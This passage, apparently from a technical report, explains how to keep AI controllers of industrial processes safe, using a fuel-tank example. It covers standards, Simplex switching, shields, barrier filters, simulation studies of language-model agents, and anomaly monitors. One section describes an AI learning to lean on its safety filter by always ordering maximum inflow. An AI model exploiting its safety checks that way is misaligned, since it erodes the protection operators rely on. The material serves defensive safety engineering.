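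Investigators blamed similar problems for the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people, according to Arkansas Online (2019). Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, World of Aviation reported. That comparison can prevent one false reading from moving the nose.

The assumption about the pilots corresponds to the 0.1 probability that the operator misses an alarm in the tank calculation. If the operator actually misses half of the alarms, the overflow rate is five times as high, even with the same equipment. An engineer should therefore measure this probability in realistic drills before relying on it.

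In 2017, intruders using malware now known as Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The danger can also come from insiders. At Buncefield, all control-room staff could change the gauge's alarm settings, although this played no known part in the accident. An AI agent that writes control programs does not need access to the safety controller, and if it had that access, it could weaken a trip by accident.

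### How the standards treat AI

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not recommend AI for functions above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an Analog Devices blog post by an engineer. The post gives complexity as a main objection, since safety engineers prefer designs simple enough that any fault would be obvious. It also cites a passage in another part of the standard that describes a role for AI in supporting supervision.

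ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the subject more fully. It sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety functions, from A1 to D. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A model decides when to shut the valve in an emergency |
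| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model diagnoses wear in the trip's valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes the trip's diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The AI sets the inflow and so changes how often the trip must act |
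| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A model plans pump maintenance from copied data |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, to cover what those standards do not. When ISO and IEC published the report, no known set of methods would reduce the risk of Class III technology enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

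The tank's AI is outside the safety system, but it is still at Level C because its behaviour affects how often the trip must act. If its model is in Class III, the example table in TR 5469 offers no accepted method even at Level C. The table also allows a model to keep learning during operation only at Level D, where separation and limits on the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function.

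One way to make the protection depend less on the AI is to assume that the AI is always wrong. Suppose it tries to overfill the tank every day and no operator responds. A single trip that fails 0.02 times a year would then allow about 0.02 overflows a year, because each failure would lead to an overflow within a day. Adding a second, fully independent trip slightly higher up, with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, reduces this to

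0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year,

provided staff repair the lower trip as soon as the upper one acts. That is one overflow in 5,000 years, five times better than the original design, even with a useless AI and an absent operator. Few owners would tolerate daily trips, but the calculation shows that simple equipment can provide protection without any assumption about the quality of the model.

TR 5469 is still current, but it describes risks and methods without setting requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. On 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the vote on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples.

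The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. Under the 2025 draft, the standard applies directly to Class I software and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although developers can apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is finished, it will refer developers of Class II systems to requirements they cannot yet use.

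Railway standards are moving in a similar direction. A draft amendment described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* would add guidance on AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

### Hazards that nobody specified

A separate trip stops only the hazards that someone thought to specify. The float switch does nothing if the AI sends diesel into a petrol tank or empties the tank so fast that the vacuum buckles its roof. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that infrastructure will always face events its designers did not model, because failures spread between connected systems in unexpected ways. A fixed limit seems poorly suited to such events, whereas an AI that monitors thousands of measurements might detect that something is wrong.

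However, Sharma and Pursiainen use this argument mainly against relying on AI. In conditions unlike its training data, an AI may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They draw on research about accidents and crises rather than tests of AI systems, but the point is reasonable. Replacing the float switch with a model would trade reliable protection against a known hazard for uncertain protection against unknown ones. An owner can keep the switch and use the model for additional warnings.

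A trip that measures something close to the harm also protects against causes its designer did not foresee. The float switch works whether the AI, a stuck valve or a saboteur causes the overfill. Engineers can add limits for other hazards, such as low pressure in the tank, and should repeat the hazard analysis when they install an AI or change what it controls. When a danger depends on several measurements at once, a safety filter can check each command before it takes effect.

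Some hazards cannot be detected by checking a simple measurement against a limit. Factories commonly protect people from robots with fences, or with laser scanners that stop the machine when anything enters a zone, so a pallet may stop the robot as well as a person. A camera with a learned model could tell the two apart, whereas nobody knows how to write a simple formula that recognises a person in an image. Stackpole (2026) writes in *Autonomy Demands Safety* that AI is already changing safety systems to let people and machines interact more closely. ISO and IEC also recognise in TR 5469 that AI could offer new ways to reduce risk.

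It is hard to show that the camera is reliable enough. If it never misses a person in n independent tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The engineer therefore needs 300 tests without a miss to support a rate below 0.01, and 3,000 to support a rate below 0.001. People may approach a robot many times a day, so the hourly rates in the SIL table apply. Showing a rate below one dangerous failure in a million hours requires three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one camera.

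A thousand cameras could collect those hours in four months, but they would all run the same model. If the model fails to recognise a person crouching in dark clothing, every camera has that weakness, and the trial may never include such a person. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that training data may leave out important cases, and that further learning can favour common situations over rare ones. A model that changes after the trial also needs new evidence.

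Much depends on whether the AI can only add stops or can also cancel them. Suppose a laser scanner misses one person in 100 and a camera misses one in ten. If either device can stop the robot and their failures are independent, both miss the person in one case in 1,000. If the camera can cancel the scanner's stop when it sees no person, the chance of failing to stop is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109,

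about 11 times as high as with the scanner alone. Unfortunately, cancelling unnecessary stops is much of what makes the camera attractive to a factory.

As a compromise, the camera can slow the robot when a person is at a distance, while the scanner always stops it when someone enters a smaller zone. If the robot needs half a second to stop and a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, that zone must extend at least 0.8 metres beyond the robot's reach, plus a margin for the scanner's delay. This reduces unnecessary stops, and a camera error does not remove the protection close to the robot.

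If no conventional sensor can recognise a hazard, the AI has to be part of the safety function, and the EU Machinery Regulation has special rules for safety components that learn. But a float switch can protect a tank from overfilling, and showing that the switch works takes far less evidence.

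## Checking each command before it takes effect

The fuel tank's trip stops the delivery only when the level reaches 9.5 metres. A safety filter can act earlier. It is software that checks each command from a controller and changes or replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The filter has to calculate whether the process can still stay within its limits once the command takes effect. A fixed range of allowed commands is not enough, because full inflow is harmless at 5 metres but dangerous at 9.4.

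### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It consists of a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller normally runs the process, but the switch gives control to the simple one while recovery is still possible. In a doctoral dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) describes this more broadly as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

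*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the items, and then checks that they are in order, which takes much less work than sorting them. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

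A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's system rejects a command if it might leave the process in a condition that the simple controller could not stabilise, and accepts all others. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft also takes over only when the aircraft is about to lose its chance to recover.

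*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The hard part is deciding when to switch to the simple controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the process within its limits from then on. The switch must happen before the process leaves this set, so a common rule shrinks the set by the distance the process can move in one time step.

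On the tank, the simple controller shuts the inlet valve. Suppose the valve takes 30 seconds to respond. At full inflow the level rises 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 metres in that time, so the highest recoverable level is 9.35 metres. If the switch checks the level once a second, the level can rise another half a centimetre between checks, so the switch should act at 9.345 metres. Below that height it can let any AI command through. At 9.4 metres with full inflow, the level is still under the limit, but it is too late for shutting the valve to keep it there.

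Simplex was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update their software while they ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). That suits it to AI models, which owners may retrain often. The simple controller and the switch stay the same, so the safety argument need not start again with each new model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that places a heavy verification burden on these simpler parts to certify advanced controllers that engineers cannot verify to current certification standards.

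*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the arrangement's guarantee holds only while the switch and the safety controller both run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can remove it. The change of controller can also be abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to tiny changes in control, and proposes blending the two controllers' outputs.

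### Shields, reachability analysis and predictive filters

A shield is a filter for reinforcement learning that permits only certain actions in each state, during both training and operation. To build one, an engineer divides the process into a finite number of states, marks the forbidden ones, and works backwards from them to find the states that leave no safe action. The shield blocks any action that could lead to either kind of state.

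For the tank, the engineer might divide the level into bands of 10 centimetres and let the AI choose no inflow, half inflow or full inflow every 20 seconds. Full inflow raises the level by one band per decision. Between 9.3 and 9.4 metres, all three choices are safe because the level can reach 9.5 metres at most. Between 9.4 and 9.5 metres, the shield permits only a shut valve. This example ignores the valve's delay. To include it, the shield would also have to track commands that have not yet taken effect, which multiplies the number of states.

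Reachability analysis uses the equations of the process and the largest disturbances the engineer allows for to find all the states from which the controller can still avoid a violation under those disturbances. *Physical AI* explains that a filter can then accept any command while the process is well inside this set and switch to a safety controller at its edge. For example, if a faulty valve on a neighbouring pipeline could let an extra 0.02 cubic metres a second into the tank for up to five minutes, the level could rise by up to 0.3 metres. Together with the 0.15 metres for the valve's delay, this lowers the highest safe level at full inflow to 9.05 metres.

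A predictive safety filter does its calculation during operation, for the current situation. It simulates the AI's proposed command followed by a backup plan, and checks that the process stays within its limits for a set period. If no backup plan works, the filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one that has a working backup plan. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) notes that such a filter can handle limits that change during operation. An operator could therefore lower the tank's limit to 9 metres during a repair. Filters that correct only the next command can make the controls swing back and forth. Planning corrections over the whole period reduces this effect.

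The prediction period has to cover the time the valve takes to close. At 9.38 metres and full inflow, a filter that looks 20 seconds ahead predicts 9.48 metres and accepts the command. But the valve takes 30 seconds to close, so the level reaches 9.53 metres before the filling stops.

### The barrier condition on the tank

A control barrier function limits how fast a process may approach its limit. On the tank, let x be the level and h the remaining margin:

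h = 9.5 − x

The tank is within its limit as long as h is not negative. The barrier condition, in the form Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use for robots, is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. The engineer chooses the constant α, here 0.005 per second. A net inflow of q raises the level by q ÷ 20 metres a second and shrinks the margin at the same speed. Putting −q ÷ 20 in place of dh/dt gives

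q ≤ 20 × 0.005 × (9.5 − x).

| Level | Remaining margin | Largest net inflow allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 m | 1 m | 0.1 m³/s (full) |
| 9.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 m³/s |
| 9.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.025 m³/s |
| 9.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Below 8.5 metres, the formula allows more inflow than the pipeline can deliver, so the filter doesn't restrict the AI. Above that level, the filter passes any command within the allowed inflow and reduces larger commands to that limit. In a system with several actuators, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed combination of commands closest to the AI's proposal.

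To see why the level never passes the limit, suppose the AI always takes the largest inflow allowed. The margin then shrinks at exactly 0.005 times its own size per second, so after t seconds it is

h(t) = h(0)·e^(−0.005t).

The margin approaches zero but never reaches it, and any smaller inflow leaves a larger margin. A process that starts in the safe set stays there, a property engineers call forward invariance.

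Filling from 8.5 to 9.4 metres takes 180 seconds at full inflow and about 460 seconds with the filter. A constant of 0.02 would allow full inflow up to 9.25 metres and cut the time to about 196 seconds, but it would leave much less room for error near the top.

If a real filter checks the level every Δt seconds, the margin after each interval is at least (1 − 0.005·Δt) times what it was before. This factor is 0.995 for checks every second and 0.7 for checks every 60 seconds, both of which are safe. For checks every five minutes it is −0.5, so there is no longer a guarantee that the level stays within the limit. At 9.0 metres, for example, the filter would allow 0.05 cubic metres a second for 300 seconds, and the level would rise 0.75 metres to 9.75.

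The proof also assumes that the valve responds at once. With a 30-second delay, the level can rise 0.15 metres at full inflow before a new command takes effect. At 9.0 metres, the filter should therefore subtract 0.15 from the remaining 0.5 metres, calculate with 0.35, and allow an inflow of only 0.035 cubic metres a second. It has to start reducing the inflow at 8.35 metres and order the valve shut at 9.35.

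Smoothing a noisy measurement also adds delay. In simulations for *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), one type of smoothing delayed the start of full braking, and the system crossed its boundary in 4 of 50 runs.

| Method | What it computes | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Whether the simple controller could still recover | The set of recoverable states, and a verified backup controller |
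| Shield | The permitted actions in each state | A finite model of states, actions and their possible results |
| Reachability analysis | All states from which a violation is avoidable | Equations of the process and the worst disturbances |
| Predictive safety filter | A safe backup plan after the proposed command | A model fast enough to simulate between commands |
| Control barrier function | How fast the process may approach the limit | A formula for the margin, and the effect of each command on it |

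### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees are mathematical statements about a model, and each of their assumptions can fail on the real tank.

The model must be accurate wherever an error could make the filter fail. If the tank's cross-section is really 18 square metres instead of 20, the basic barrier filter still works, because it orders the inflow to stop at 9.5 metres whatever the cross-section is. But if a worn valve lets through 0.002 cubic metres a second when shut, the level keeps rising at a tenth of a millimetre a second. The tank then overflows 83 minutes after reaching the limit, even though the filter gave the right command according to its model.

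A safety filter built on a learned model can also become unreliable when the controller's behavior changes. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) tested such a filter on simulated machines, with a safety margin that covered about 95% of the model's errors. After training, the new controllers behaved differently from the one that had produced the model's data, and in the worst case on the simulated drones, the margin covered only 3% of the errors. Collecting data with larger random variations in the commands restored coverage to between 88% and 96%. Recalculating the margin alone made it so large that the motors could not always meet the filter's requirements.

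Disturbances have to stay within the bounds the engineer assumed. The reachability calculation allowed for a leak of 0.02 cubic metres a second lasting five minutes. A leak of 0.06 cubic metres a second that nobody stops can by itself fill the tank from 9.05 metres to the rim in a little over five minutes. The unnoticed rise in flow at Buncefield was a disturbance of this kind.

A filter also depends on its sensors. If the level reading sticks at 7 metres, the barrier formula allows 0.25 cubic metres a second, which is more than the pipeline can deliver, so the filter passes every command until the tank overflows. A reading that is 30 centimetres too low raises the real limit from 9.5 to 9.8 metres. *Physical AI* says a filter needs recent measurements with justified bounds on their error, and a fallback for when its calculation fails.

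The actuators have to be able to make the correction. The tank's inlet valve can stop fuel coming in but cannot remove any, so it cannot prevent the level from rising when the fuel warms. If petrol at 9.5 metres warms by 10 °C, it expands by about 1% and rises about another 9 centimetres. In the tests by Kushwaha and Biron, a drone that was 5% heavier than expected broke its altitude limit in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks, even with the filter. Giving the filter a far more accurate model did not help. The drone's motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the available correction.

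Finally, the limit has to cover the real hazard. Fuel that enters an empty tank too fast can build up static electricity and cause a spark, so operators fill slowly until the fuel covers the inlet. The level filter, however, allows full inflow when the tank is empty. The drone filter had a similar gap. Under the best-performing training method, the drones never broke a limit in the filter, but they broke other limits, such as those on speed and tilt, in 6.3% and 12.6% of time steps on the two three-dimensional tasks. That was about as often as without the filter.

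### Experiments with AI behind a filter

Most of the recent evidence comes from simulations. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, a distillation column and 11 automatic safety functions. The 20 scenarios involved failed pumps, false sensor readings or lost cooling. The agents could change set points, start spare pumps and take a few other operator actions, but they could not bypass the safety functions. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

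The experiment compared five ways of handling the agent's commands, all of which rejected malformed ones. The first accepted every other command. The second had the same language model review each command, the third simulated 30 minutes of its effects, the fourth applied fixed rules about evidence and procedures, and the fifth combined the rules with a simulation. In one series, GPT-5 nano made a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted, and in the other it did so only after new events such as alarms.

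| Check on commands | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, event-driven | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 stops | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The checks helped most when an agent intervened repeatedly or was weak. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. The simulation check led to a different response that kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. But the checks made almost no difference for two of the other models, and the fixed rules caused one extra stop with Qwen3.

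Review by the same language model looks like a poor substitute for a filter. It made results worse in two of the five series, letting through some harmful commands and blocking some useful ones. The fixed rules did much better with Llama. With them, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes in four scenarios with a single failed pump, where it had done nothing without the rules. Filling in the required record may have guided it to the answer, so the improvement may not have come from blocking bad commands.

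Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. The simulation check also used a perfect copy of the plant, which no real owner has.

In another simulation, a language model set the purity targets of a distillation column every five minutes. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a gate between the model and the column. The gate copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the result against nine limits. If the proposal broke a limit, the gate replaced it with the last target it had accepted.

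The gate mattered most when the feed rate suddenly rose by 20%. At one operating point, the ungated model replaced the specified purity target with the column's drifting purity in six of ten runs. In one of those runs, the lighter substance made up 69% of the bottom product instead of the specified 1%. The gate reduced the median accumulated error from 6.4 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.5 to 0.77. A conventional predictive controller had an error of about 0.38 on this kind of task, so it remained a better choice than the language model, even though the gate made the model's performance tolerable.

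Rosenthal also found two weaknesses in the gate. It missed the start of the drift because each small change was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too, and the gate then blocked the model from returning to the specification. Rewriting the model's instructions prevented the problem in all ten test runs.

The other weakness was that the plant's required purity, 99%, was also the gate's upper limit, so tiny overshoots counted as violations. These overshoots accounted for 534 of the 590 interventions in the larger test. At one operating point, the gate rejected the specification itself and all 50 runs ended at the first decision. The fuel tank would have the same problem if its target and its limit were both 9.5 metres.

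In Kushwaha and Biron's tests of learned controllers on six simulated tasks with drones and a pole balanced on a cart, their best-performing method never broke the limits set in the filter. Without a filter, two standard learning methods broke those limits in up to 58% and 74% of episodes. The filter reduced the score on the cart tasks by 1% to 4%. On a running robot with a speed limit, the score fell by almost three-quarters, but the limit itself caused most of that drop. The unfiltered robot got its score by speeding in 98% of time steps, and a controller trained with penalties for speeding scored about the same as the filtered one.

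Filters can also improve performance when unsafe actions interfere with the task. *CoFreeVLA* (2026) tested six models that controlled two-armed robots. Using a learned estimate of collision risk to stop or change risky movements cut the average collision rate from 54% to 23% and raised the success rate from 45% to 61%. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a guard for navigation agents blocked risky forward moves and steered around the obstacle. Collisions fell by 62% to 98%, and success rates rose by 7 to 29 percentage points. Neither result is mathematically guaranteed.

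In building heating, the limit can be an energy budget rather than a hazard. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-month simulation in which a filter limited the heating valve by dividing the remaining energy by the remaining time. The filter ensured that the building met the grid operator's requests, which the AI alone sometimes failed to do. It also raised electricity costs by about 7% and discomfort by 3%, compared with the AI alone.

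### When the AI relies on its filter

An AI that trains behind a filter may never learn the limit. If the tank's AI is rewarded for fast filling and not penalized for corrections, it can order full inflow at every level and rely on the filter to reduce it. With ten deliveries a day, the filter then has to correct the AI 3,650 times a year, whereas a more cautious AI might need only one correction. If a technician bypasses the filter for a test, the next delivery will raise the level until it activates the trip.

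Adding the filter only after training can also cause problems. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, say that it often worsens performance and robustness. They studied, in simulation and on a small real drone, ways to include the filter in training so that the controller learns to account for it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that training with a filter need not limit the performance a controller can eventually reach, provided the filter is permissive enough.

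To keep an AI from relying on the filter, designers usually penalize corrections during training. The AI loses reward whenever the filter changes its command, and it loses more for a larger change. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both a filter and a penalty of this kind, then removed the filter. The robot could still avoid obstacles and climb stairs. A plant owner would have little reason to remove the filter, but the result suggests that an AI can learn to stay within a limit.

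Kushwaha and Biron used a similar penalty. When they switched the filter off after training, no more than 2.1% of episodes on any drone task were unsafe on average, so the filter had become a backup. The penalty also solved a training problem. Without it, the AI learned nothing in four of ten runs on the two cart tasks, because the filter turned a wide range of proposals into the same action and the AI couldn't find out which proposal was better. With the penalty, all four runs succeeded.

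A filter that is constantly active acts as part of the controller and can change how the whole system behaves. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) simulated faulty automatic assistance for a pilot. Without a filter, the aircraft followed its intended path 8% to 77% less accurately than when the pilot flew alone. The filter kept the error within 14% of the pilot's, but it was active 67% to 100% of the time.

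*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) found that a standard barrier filter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within bounds, but the control loop lost all of its stability margins while the filter was active. These margins measure how much extra delay or amplification a loop can tolerate before it starts to oscillate. An owner should therefore record how often the filter acts, and test the AI in a simulator with the filter off.

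### Larger plants

The tank has one important variable, but the plant in *OperAItor* has 113. Dividing each variable into 100 steps gives 100 states for one variable, a million for three and a trillion for six. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* puts the limit of exact reachability calculations at about six continuous variables.

Neural networks can estimate the safe set for larger systems, but without guaranteeing safety. In the same work, this approach greatly reduced violations during training on a simulated car with more than 40 inputs. A different filter, which simulated the car coming to a stop after each proposed command, did guarantee safety because a stationary car was safe in those tests. A process that needs constant cooling has no equally simple safe state, so its filter would have to show that cooling can continue for as long as the heat lasts.

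Engineers can also divide the plant into parts. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), each part has a contract that states what it guarantees if its neighbours meet their own contracts. The pipeline's filter could guarantee a flow of no more than 0.1 cubic metres a second, and the tank's filter could then rely on that limit without a model of the pipeline.

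Limits can still conflict. Shutting the inlet valve quickly protects the tank but may raise the pipeline's pressure above its own limit, leaving no command that satisfies both limits. In simulations reported in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a conventional predictive filter failed to find any acceptable command when the noise was high. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limit may be exceeded and what the system does when the calculation has no solution.

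Computing time is another obstacle. In the event-driven tests by Vyas and Mercangöz, GPT-5 nano took an average of 8 seconds per decision without a check and 118 seconds with the simulation. Mistral took 405 seconds. The simulated plant was paused while the agents and filters worked, but the level in the fuel tank would keep changing, and at full inflow it would rise 59 centimetres in 118 seconds.

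Simple rules are much faster and can cover thousands of set points. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent for a real air-handling test plant. Before each command takes effect, fixed code checks whether the agent may change that set point, whether the value is in range and whether a person has intervened recently. The code also limits the size and frequency of changes. Such rules do not predict what the process will do. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) acknowledges that the safety layer for its coating machine, which is run by a language model, restricts the machine but contains no model of the coating process.

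When a proof is not feasible, an owner can test the AI and its filter together. Kushwaha and Biron ran 300 new episodes for each filter setting and accepted a setting if no more than eight were unsafe. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 20 is unsafe, without any assumption about the filter's model. The guarantee is weak for a tank filled ten times a day, which could still exceed its limit every other day. The result applies only to the tested version of the AI under the tested conditions, so each retraining requires another 300 episodes.

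## Monitoring for anomalies and drift

Valves wear, suppliers change their fuel and technicians replace sensors, so the fuel tank's operating conditions can drift from those in which engineers tested its AI and safety filter. Anomaly monitoring continuously compares the behaviour of the process and the AI with what is expected, so that staff can detect this drift before the filter or the trip has to act.

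A monitor can watch the process, the AI's inputs or the AI's outputs. Watching the process means checking levels, flows and valve positions, whatever is controlling them. The AI's inputs are the readings as the model receives them, which can differ from what the operator sees. If a software update sends the level in centimetres instead of metres, the screen may still show 7 metres while the model receives 700. The outputs are the AI's commands, which an engineer can compare with earlier commands in similar conditions or with those of a simple PID controller. If the AI usually orders a tenth of full inflow at 9.2 metres but today orders full inflow, something is wrong even though no reading is out of range.

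| Term | Meaning | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Any departure from expected behaviour, whatever the cause | The level rises less than the metered inflow implies |
| Fault | Equipment or software that does not work as it should | The level gauge jams at 7 metres |
| Attack | Deliberate interference | An intruder sends a false reading of 7 metres |
| Drift | Loss of a model's accuracy as the process or its data move away from the training data | The valve wears, and the AI's predictions of the level get worse each month |

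The data show an anomaly but not its cause. A jammed gauge and a false signal can produce the same reading, but one calls for a technician and the other for a security team. *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies* (2026) treats telling them apart as a separate problem. Many anomalies, such as a delivery at an unusual hour, are harmless.

### Limits, balances and running totals

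The simplest monitor compares one measurement with a fixed limit, such as an alarm that sounds when the level in a tank reaches 9 metres. Engineers can also limit the rate of change. If the tank cannot fill faster than 5 millimetres a second, a jump of half a metre in one second means a bad reading. Fixed limits are quick and easy to check, but they miss problems that occur while the reading is within its normal range, such as a leak when the level is 6 metres.

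Statistical process control sets the limits from the normal variation of the process. Suppose deliveries average 700 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20. The usual limits lie three standard deviations from the average, here at 640 and 760 seconds. If delivery times follow a bell curve, about one normal delivery in 370 falls outside these limits, so ten deliveries a day would produce a false alarm about every 37 days. A delivery of 790 seconds might reveal a clogged pipeline filter long before the level comes near one of its limits. CISA suggests the same technique for an AI's outputs, giving the example of an algorithm that checks a maintenance model's predicted downtimes for outliers.

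A physical model can make the comparison much sharper. On the tank, the model is the earlier check of the level reading against the metered fuel, which engineers call a mass balance. The difference between the predicted and the measured rise is called a residual:

r = (V_in − V_out) ÷ 20 − Δx

V_in and V_out are the metered volumes in cubic metres, and Δx is the measured rise in metres. If a net 2.4 cubic metres enter in a minute, the level should rise by 12 centimetres. A measured rise of 11.8 centimetres leaves a residual of 2 millimetres, or 40 litres of missing fuel.

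A single residual of that size is weak evidence of a leak, because gauges and meters have errors. Suppose these errors are independent from one minute to the next and give the residual a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. A leak of 40 litres a minute shifts the residual by one standard deviation. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations, the alarm has a 2.3% chance of going off each minute, so detection takes 44 minutes on average, during which about 1,760 litres escape.

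A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, finds the leak sooner by adding up small deviations. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) contrasts this approach with static detectors, which judge one measurement at a time. iTeh's *Control charts*, a summary of the ISO standard on the method, gives the principle as subtracting a target value from each observation and summing the differences. In the version that looks for losses, the test updates a running total S every minute:

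S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − k)

Here z is the residual divided by its standard deviation, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. If k = 0.5 and z is 1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and then 0.9, S goes from 0 to 0.7, 0.6, 1.6 and then 2.0. The 40-litre leak adds an average of 0.5 a minute to S, so with h = 5 the alarm sounds after about ten minutes.

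SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, gives 0.5 as the typical value of k and uses 5 as its default for h. A limit of 5 is too low for a monitor that checks every minute. The table uses a standard approximation for the average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of observations before a signal.

| Limit h | Average time to detect the 40-litre leak | Average time between false alarms |
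|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 98 days |
| 12 | 24 minutes | 2 years |

Raising the alarm threshold h by one delays detection by about two more minutes but multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7, which makes the change well worthwhile for a slow leak.

### Learned detectors and unfamiliar inputs

A large plant has hundreds of measurements, and nobody has equations for all the ways they depend on one another. A learned detector estimates those relationships from recordings of normal operation. It either predicts the next readings or compresses and reconstructs the current ones, then turns the error into a score. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *PhaseNet++* (2026), for example, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on its normal validation data.

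Training on normal data suits industry because, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), normal operation is repetitive and easier to record than a wide variety of attacks. The models range from classical statistics to deep neural networks and foundation models pretrained on large datasets. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes another option, in which a language model writes a compact detector that a person can read.

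A related test checks whether the AI's current input resembles its training data. It has to consider the variables together, because a combination can be unusual even when each value is normal. Suppose that in training the valve opening averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the inflow averaged 0.05 cubic metres a second with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the two had a correlation of 0.95. If the valve is now 60% open and the inflow is 0.04, each value is only one standard deviation from its average. The combination is unusual because the valve is more open than average while the inflow is below average, and in training the two usually rose and fell together.

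The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two variables that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

With a = 1 and b = −1, the result is 3.9 ÷ 0.0975 = 40. If the inflow had been 0.06, the result would have been about 1. When both variables follow a bell curve, only one normal reading in 1,000 exceeds 13.8, so 40 strongly suggests a blockage, a weak pump or a bad meter.

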